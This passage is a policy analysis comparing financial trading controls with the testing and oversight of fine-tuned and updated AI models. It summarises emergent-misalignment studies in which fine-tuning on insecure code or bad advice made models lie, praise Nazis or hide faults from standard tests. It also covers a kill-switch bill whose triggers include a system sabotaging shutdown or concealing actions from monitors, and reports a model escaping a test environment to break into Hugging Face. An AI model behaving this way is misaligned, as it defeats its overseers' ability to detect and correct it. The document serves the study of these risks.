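The broker can do all this without reading the fund's code, because every order has a price and a size that software can compare with a limit. An AI developer that hosts a customer's fine-tune can also see everything the model writes, but it can't tell good advice from bad by checking a simple number.

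### Software bought from a supplier

A trading firm that buys an algorithm answers for it as if it had written the code. Article 4 of RTS 6 makes the firm "fully responsible" and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. If the firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, the supplier can promise by contract to meet it, but the firm remains responsible.

ESMA expects the contract to let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise, a fault outside working hours might continue until someone at the supplier responded.

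A company with a hosted fine-tune resembles both the broker's client and the buyer of an algorithm. It can easily suspend the model by stopping its requests. But it knows little about the model, since it normally sees neither the weights nor the data the developer used to train the original model.

### Fine-tuning a hosted model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims in the insurer's style. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The insurer uploads a file of at least 10 sample requests, and preferably 50 to start with, along with the answers it wants. It chooses a base model, OpenAI trains a customised version, and the insurer's software calls that version by its own identifier. OpenAI advises customers to keep some examples out of the training file and use them to compare the new version with the original.

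Developers can check a fine-tune at three points. According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, its Azure cloud service, which also offers fine-tuning, screened the training data first. If the screening found harmful content above a set severity, the job failed and Microsoft told the customer which categories of content were responsible.

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit acts. OpenAI blocks the model if it fails more examples than any category's threshold allows. Microsoft also evaluated the finished model before customers could deploy it.

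The third check happens during use. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, or block an individual user's access. Customers can attach a user identifier to each request, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole customer. Brokers must similarly give each client, trading desk and trader a unique code.

These are separate controls under the developer's authority, as in direct electronic access. They detect forbidden content better than they detect a change in the model's character. A data filter for hate and violence would flag little in a file of badly written code, and OpenAI's 13 categories don't include deception or flattery.

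The safety checks need change control too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a fine-tune of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety checks. The customer reran an older job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. Neither post identified the cause. A customer in this position cannot tell whether the model, the training process or the test has changed.

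### Insecure code and malicious answers

The main evidence for testing a fine-tuned model well outside its intended task is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

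The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still high for a model fine-tuned only on code.

Betley's team used two main comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not become misaligned either, at least on the original tests. This suggests that the misaligned models had learned the apparent intention behind the answers, since giving someone flawed code without a warning is hostile, unlike supplying it for a lesson.

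In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison with secure code on four models. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
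| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did the most harm in every case, but training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so a customer has reason to test for safety even when the training file is harmless. A knowledge test would not be a substitute, because Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on a 57-subject exam after training on insecure code.

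### How common the effect is

Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many might train one on outdated or subtly wrong advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each set of answers made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

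The researchers generated these wrong answers with a model, and ordinary data appears less dangerous. When they trained on material written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found the effect less common than the first reports implied. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights.

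Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight smaller open models, of 4 to 70 billion weights, with 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, excluding items from the same field as the training data. Six of the models changed substantially, with no clear relationship to size. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the 13 sets contained something other than insecure code. Domingues and colleagues' insecure-code models had an average misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions.

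That zero was misleading because the same models had become more discriminatory. Deception rose in all eight models and was the largest change for nine of the 13 training sets, although it was already common before fine-tuning. A single misalignment rate measures the overall size of a change fairly well but can fail to show which behaviors changed.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Recent models may be more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because it left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

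*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. The researchers produced misalignment, and a few good examples at first seemed to cure it almost at once, but this was largely a result of differences in the length of the training answers. When they evened out the lengths, the models again went back and forth between good and bad behaviour. An effect this sensitive to incidental details is hard to predict from a description of the training file, which strengthens the case for testing the finished model.

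### Faults that a standard test misses

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. A developer might conclude that a little extra training could repair any suspect fine-tuned model.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a repair can be superficial. The researchers took models trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 further examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code.

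Mixing good and bad examples in one file had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the file, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format. Models trained on insecure code meant for teaching had passed the original tests, but they could fail when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

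The insurer's customers will write to the model in the same form as the letters in its training file, so a hidden fault is most likely to appear in normal use. The developer has the file, so it can test for this by rewriting its general safety questions in the style of those letters, putting both versions to the original and fine-tuned models, and comparing the four sets of answers.

Developers can also try to prevent the fault during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models as training progressed and found that the models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. Stopping at that point avoided the problem. OpenAI's customers cannot easily use this method, because OpenAI saves a copy only after each full pass through the data, and these models went wrong during the first pass. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein made the training adjustments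 much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recommends that companies selling fine-tuning mix the customer's file with safety examples, chosen because an aligned and a misaligned model respond to them very differently. This method worked best of the defences the paper compared. Mixed data can also hide a fault, so a developer using this method should still test with prompts that resemble the customer's file.

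### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act requires a model's provider, normally the company that developed it, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

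A common estimate of training computation is

computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the insurer starts with a model of 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The insurer's file has 6,000 examples, as many as Betley's, with an average of 500 tokens each. That is 3 million tokens, and one pass through them takes

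6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

The insurer would have to do about 1.7 million times as much training to become a provider.

Customers often cannot find out how much computation the original model took. In that case, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower figure is about 26,000 times the insurer's total.

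A company can calculate the threshold before training, and it spares thousands of small businesses the paperwork of a model developer. But it is a poor guide to how far behaviour has changed, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o praise Nazis. Under ESMA's definition, a change is material if it may alter behaviour, so the same fine-tune would need a new test.

If the insurer's fine-tuning stays below the threshold, the insurer does not become the provider of a new model, and the developer remains the provider of the original. The insurer may have other duties under the AI Act because of the product it builds, particularly if the Act treats the use as high-risk. But the guidelines do not make the developer answer for its customers' fine-tunes as a broker answers for its clients' orders. OpenAI's 13-category check is its own policy, so it can weaken the check more freely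 than a French broker can relax the controls in RTS 6.

### Weights that a developer cannot recall

OpenAI can block a fine-tuned model on its own servers, much as a broker can disconnect a client. A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, as Alibaba does with many Qwen models and Google does with Gemma. Anyone can then download the weights, fine-tune the model on their own computers and run it without passing any of the developer's checks. Market regulators banned the equivalent in trading, known as naked access, in which clients sent orders to an exchange without passing their broker's checks.

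If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask users to switch. It can also ask download sites to remove the old file and cloud companies to stop offering it, which may affect many users. But it cannot delete private copies and may not know who has them. Models fine-tuned from the faulty version may also be circulating under other names.

Publishing the weights also rules out the kind of staged rollout that trading firms use, because the first person to download them can keep and share the entire model. The developer can first let a small group try the model on its own servers, but it has to find serious faults before it publishes.

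Open weights give the customer more control. An insurer that runs its own copy can suspend it without anyone's consent, keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes and examine the model's internal workings. This arrangement fits ESMA's expectations for bought-in algorithms better than a hosted model does. But the insurer has to provide its own safety checks, and no developer runs a second set.

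### When the base model retires

A fine-tune consists of adjustments to one set of weights. If the developer replaces the base model, the customer cannot assume that the adjustments will have the same effect on the new one, so it has to train and test again. Trading firms have a lighter version of this problem. They must repeat conformance testing after a material change to an exchange's systems, but they can usually keep their algorithms.

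According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a fine-tune remains available only until OpenAI retires its base model. In April 2026 the company gave six months' notice that it would remove fine-tuned versions of five older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, on October 23. It recommended replacing GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano. But in June its fine-tuning guide listed only three models that customers could fine-tune, all from the GPT-4.1 family. Customers who moved to GPT-5.4 nano therefore could not fine-tune it, and would have to try to get the same behaviour from written instructions.

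OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Its separate evaluation platform was due to shut down on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them in the same autumn that some were replacing their models.

If a base model that 1,000 customers have fine-tuned is retired, they all need a replacement by the same date, and each has to test its own. Six months is probably enough for a company that has kept its training file and tests. But OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model sooner if it raises safety or legal concerns, which may leave customers very little time. The insurer can prepare by keeping a second model ready that uses written instructions instead of fine-tuning, and testing it on the same claims letters whenever it tests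 the first.

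## When a changed AI model must be tested again: company frameworks and laws

An AI developer that retrains a model or edits its prompt has to decide whether its earlier test results still apply. ESMA expects trading firms to ask whether a change "may alter" an algorithm's behaviour. The largest AI developers have written their own criteria for when to retest, and since January 2026 California has required them to publish and follow these criteria. Most of the criteria concern whether a model has become more capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon, and few cover changes in how it behaves.

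### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. One such level is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A reassessment checks whether a changed model has reached a new level.

Google has the most explicit procedure for updates. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, staff fully assess a new model before first releasing it outside the company. After a further round of post-training, they run a quicker check using the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's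 risks.

The quick check compares the new version with the last one that Google fully assessed. This guards against many small updates adding up to a large change without a full assessment, as with the trading model retrained every weekend. But the framework doesn't define "meaningful" or "material" numerically, so Google's staff decide how large an increase must be to count. An online review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the updated framework an improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

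The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers new or updated deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks are not addressed by an existing safeguards report. These include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. They also include any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

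OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is circular, because OpenAI has to measure the updated model to find out whether it has improved unexpectedly. Under a footnote, a version fine-tuned from a model below the "High" danger level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe the new version's capability has risen significantly. An internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

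In the same version, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, on the grounds that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI published this version in the same month that it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Google tracks "harmful manipulation", but only where misuse could reasonably cause large-scale harm.

Anthropic reviews its models' risks mainly on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, it publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. If it decides that certain risks from a model used only inside the company significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it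 has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The policy does not say how Anthropic measures "significantly". Version 2.0, from October 2024, was more precise. It called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with better training methods. The reporting schedule in version 3.4 partly replaces these rules, since Anthropic cannot postpone a report by classing each update as minor. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks in its first year. At that rate, a six-monthly report would cover two or three updates that users already had.

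Anthropic's policy also applies to changes in safeguards. If the company departs from the protections described in a risk report, it must record noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next one. A similar rule at Citigroup would have drawn attention to the price threshold that staff raised in March 2020 and did not review for two years.

A bad test result now has less definite consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 3.4, the company instead explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

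### The EU's rules for systems and models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

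Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool documents a monthly retraining on new applications and sets limits on how far the error rates for men and women may differ. A retraining within those limits needs no new assessment. If the maker later adapts the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, the tool must be assessed again because its purpose has changed.

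How much this allowance permits depends on how precisely the provider has to describe its plans. "Monthly retraining to improve accuracy" could cover almost any change, while a plan with error limits covers far fewer. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

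General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under separate duties that have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models can demonstrate compliance by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which commits them to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle". Under the code, each developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation, it must update the report. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before releasing the new version.

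OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets EU and Californian rules. It gives three examples of what could lead OpenAI to update its report on a model: a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

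The Code also covers changes in a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A tendency to flatter is a propensity, so the Code could apply to an update like GPT-4o's, but only if the developer concluded that flattery affected one of the large-scale risks in its report, such as manipulation of the public. Under its framework, OpenAI takes what it calls an exploratory approach to that risk, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework also includes a provision under which the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, but doesn't commit the company to running them.

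### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations used in the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give basic facts, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

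The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to meet that description. JD Supra's legal guide *California SB 53* advises developers to define the term in their internal policies, and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural change.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, defines a substantial modification as any update to an AI system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. This is close to ESMA's definition for trading algorithms. The legislature did not use this existing definition in SB 53, and the yearly review of definitions required by *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* does not cover "substantially modified" either.

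Developers that define "substantial modification" for themselves still face some limits. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company's framework says that every new round of post-training is a substantial modification, the company breaks the law by ignoring that rule, but it would have less to comply with if it wrote a narrower one.

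In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group argued, according to Fortune (2026), that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with high cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". This dispute concerned safeguards, but a developer and a regulator could just as easily disagree about whether an update was substantial.

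SB 53 leaves another gap when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, argues that the law clearly covers the developer's own changes but not those by an unaffiliated company. The gap matters most for models with public weights.

OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

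New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original version did not require a transparency report, but the amendment added one for new and substantially modified models, based on California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York also makes developers describe for themselves when a modification is large enough to require disclosure (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

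New York may eventually be stricter, because the Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that this office can adopt rules as needed. The office could therefore try to define "substantially modified" for every developer without new legislation. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience checking how companies apply their own policies.

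Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit is required even if the developer has classed all its updates as minor. An auditor who retested a sample of those updates could check whether the developer had classed them correctly.

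These laws leave so much to developers partly because stricter bills were hard to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

### Agreeing on changes in advance: American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed approach to software that its maker keeps retraining. The maker of a medical device normally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For an AI device, that could mean a submission for every retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed makers to agree on changes with the FDA beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years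 later.

The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes each intended modification and includes a protocol covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. The plan also includes an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and in combination. Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol, keeps records and does not change the device's intended use.

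Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals. Each new version must detect at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 88% of normal scans, measured on test scans kept out of training.

| Proposed change | Test result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on scans from ten more hospitals | Detects 94%, clears 89% | Release the new version under the plan |
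| Retrain again to catch more bleeds | Detects 96%, clears 85% | Keep the current version, or make a new submission |
| Offer the software for children as well as adults | Not covered by the plan | Make a new submission |

The company might want to release the second version because it detects more bleeds. But it would also raise 150 false alarms for every 1,000 normal scans, up from 110 for the previous version. Because the company fixed both pass marks in advance, it cannot use the better detection to excuse the extra false alarms. OpenAI had no such rule when it released its April 2025 update.

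If the company tests 20 retrained versions on the same scans, one may reach a fixed pass mark by luck, so the company needs fresh scans from time to time.

The FDA accepted a predetermined change control plan before Congress wrote such plans into law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, and in its 2021 action plan for medical AI it highlighted the maker's use of such a plan. This shows that the approach is workable for a narrow device. It is weak evidence that the later updates are safe, because a maker that follows its plan does not have to send the FDA a new submission with the results, so outsiders see little of them.

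### Two changes under each rule

A hypothetical large developer runs its chatbot on a model above California's 10²⁶ threshold and plans two changes. The first is a new round of post-training on the same base model, which would make the chatbot's answers warmer and raise its general benchmark scores by one percentage point. The second is a new line in the system prompt telling the model to keep its final answers under 100 words. Neither change would make the model noticeably better at dangerous tasks. The first is similar to OpenAI's April 2025 update, and the second to the length limits that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code.

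The last two rows of the table assume that the developer has built the same model into a hiring tool and a medical device.

| Rule | New round of post-training | One-line prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Quick capability check, probably no full assessment | No check specified |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No new assessment without a significant rise in capability | No new assessment |
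| Anthropic's policy | No separate analysis, but the next regular report covers the model | No separate analysis |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report only if the change undermines the case for accepting the risks | Updated report very unlikely |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Transparency report if the developer's own definition covers the change | Almost certainly no report |
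| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028, whatever the developer changes | Same yearly audit |
| AI Act, for the hiring tool | New conformity assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Same test, so possibly a new assessment |
| FDA, for the medical device | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no plan covers it | Same test, so possibly a new submission |

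Only Google's framework calls for a check directly because of the post-training. That check would probably find nothing wrong because it looks at general performance, which barely changed, while the developer's problem is the warmer tone. An update as flattering as GPT-4o's could therefore pass through all three company frameworks without a full reassessment.

The company frameworks and the transparency reports are even less likely to cover the prompt edit, because they are mainly about models and the edit doesn't change the weights. The AI Act's high-risk rules and the FDA's rules apply to the whole product, so if a 100-word limit made the medical software leave out a warning, the maker would have to treat the edit as seriously as a retraining. ESMA's definition would include both changes.

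Developers often do more than their frameworks require. OpenAI ran several kinds of test on its April 2025 update, and a year later Anthropic promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's prompt. But a company can drop a voluntary test when a release is urgent, and users may not find out.

### How broad the trigger should be

The case for a broad trigger is that some harmful changes have been small. A sentence about length made Claude write worse code, and a few retired lines led Grok to praise Hitler. Nobody could have reliably identified these edits as harmful in advance by asking whether they made the model more capable. Anthropic has supported a trigger narrower than ESMA's. Its proposed federal law would require developers to publish a document on each model's testing and safeguards and update it "if models are substantially modified".

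The same proposal calls for "flexible, lightweight requirements", and Anthropic's policy suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models instead of just one release. OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models follows similar reasoning. Both companies change their products so often that a full assessment each time would either take up much of their safety staff's time or become a formality. Some of the work is also slow and expensive. OpenAI's framework mentions laboratory studies by outside experts as one way to confirm that a model has reached a dangerous level, and repeating them after a change as small as a new line about word limits would be wasteful.

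The objection about cost is much weaker for tests of ordinary behaviour. Detecting a drop in success from 70% to 67% takes about 3,750 coding tasks per version. If each task costs $1 to run and the developer edits its prompt five times a week, testing every edit costs

3,750 × $1 × 5 × 52 = $975,000 a year

That is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The $1 figure is an assumption, and long tasks can cost far more. A large developer could afford this much testing, but a start-up with $2 million in revenue could not, which is a good reason to set duties by company size.

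A developer can save money by running inexpensive tests on every change and the expensive assessment only on changes that do badly on them. Google's framework already has two steps like these. To catch a fault like GPT-4o's, the framework's first step would have to measure flattery, honesty and similar behaviour as well as benchmark scores.

Delay is the more serious objection, because a rule that slows harmful changes also slows repairs. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on the night it recognised the flattery problem. If it had first had to complete a two-week assessment, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the faulty version until OpenAI restored the old model, and a strict rule might have delayed the restoration too.

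A rule could let a developer make an urgent repair immediately and test it within the next few days. This exception would need limits, since Knight's engineers also thought they were making an urgent repair when they removed the working code from seven servers. The developer could first spend a few minutes trying the repair on a small share of current traffic to see whether it made matters worse. The developer would also have to record who declared the emergency and why, so that an auditor could check whether developers were releasing ordinary updates as urgent repairs.

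## Proposals to apply trading limits and kill switches to AI

An AI developer decides for itself whether a fault in an update is serious enough to act on quickly. In trading, a broker or an exchange can make that decision if the firm does not. Since 2024, officials, legislators and researchers have proposed stops imposed by outsiders, or automatic limits, for AI too. They disagree about whether to stop the trading, the model or only the payment.

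### A halt for markets full of AI traders

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but the models would keep running.

Breeden worries that AI agents, which act with little human supervision, may all respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose 200 firms each have an agent with a limit of €10 million, and a false headline leads every agent to sell €5 million of shares within a minute. Together they sell €1 billion without exceeding any firm's limit, so only a control that covers the whole market could react.

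Breeden raised this as a question to explore and did not name a trigger, an authority or a way to resume trading. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm to find out which agent design features lead to herding. Resuming trading would be difficult because the same agents might sell again if the firms switched them back on while the false headline was still circulating, much as NYSE's restarted system received the same false information in January 2023.

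There may be time to work this out. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that in November 2026 traders still thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for a while.

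### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill, would allow the government to stop an AI system itself. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

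The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require these companies to be able to stop a system from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing its rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS could order a company to act if it determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

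- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

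The last trigger has no minimum level of harm, so a chatbot that flattered users to win their approval could arguably meet it, although the bill's sponsors say the bill is meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The main protection against a drastic response to a minor fault is that DHS would have to keep its order proportionate.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, so a company that had repaired its system would not know what evidence DHS needed to let it resume.

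The reporting deadline is also long. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while OpenAI found the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update and largely withdrew the update within five days of first releasing it. DHS would need another way to learn of a fast-moving incident in time to stop it.

It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the two events its sponsors cite. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) names an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and two Anthropic models with advanced hacking capabilities. The Commerce Department's export restrictions had temporarily blocked access to the Anthropic models, according to *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

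Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the model had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. In the Anthropic case, the government was worried about what the models could do, and the bill does not count a dangerous capability as an incident.

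In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, when he would join the House Democratic leadership. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked a similar bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, in September.

Giella also quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who prefers mandatory monitoring because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. But a duty to monitor does not establish who must stop a system or when, and at both Knight and Citigroup, monitoring systems produced warnings that did not lead staff to stop the orders.

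The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* mocks the idea of an AI that changes the passwords on its servers to lock out its operators, and calls such science fiction a poor basis for policy. If an AI did this, a kill switch on the same servers would be useless. A developer can guard against this by keeping the switch on equipment the model cannot reach, just as an exchange's kill switch is outside its members' systems.

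### Limits on an agent's actions

Most faults are too small for a government order, but a company can set its own automatic limits. In May 2026, Phil Venables, the first security chief of both Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud according to the podcast site Zencastr, mapped controls from high-frequency trading to AI agents. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a Substack essay by meelod, argues that AI does not need a literal circuit breaker, and that the useful lesson from finance is to have working controls before a failure.

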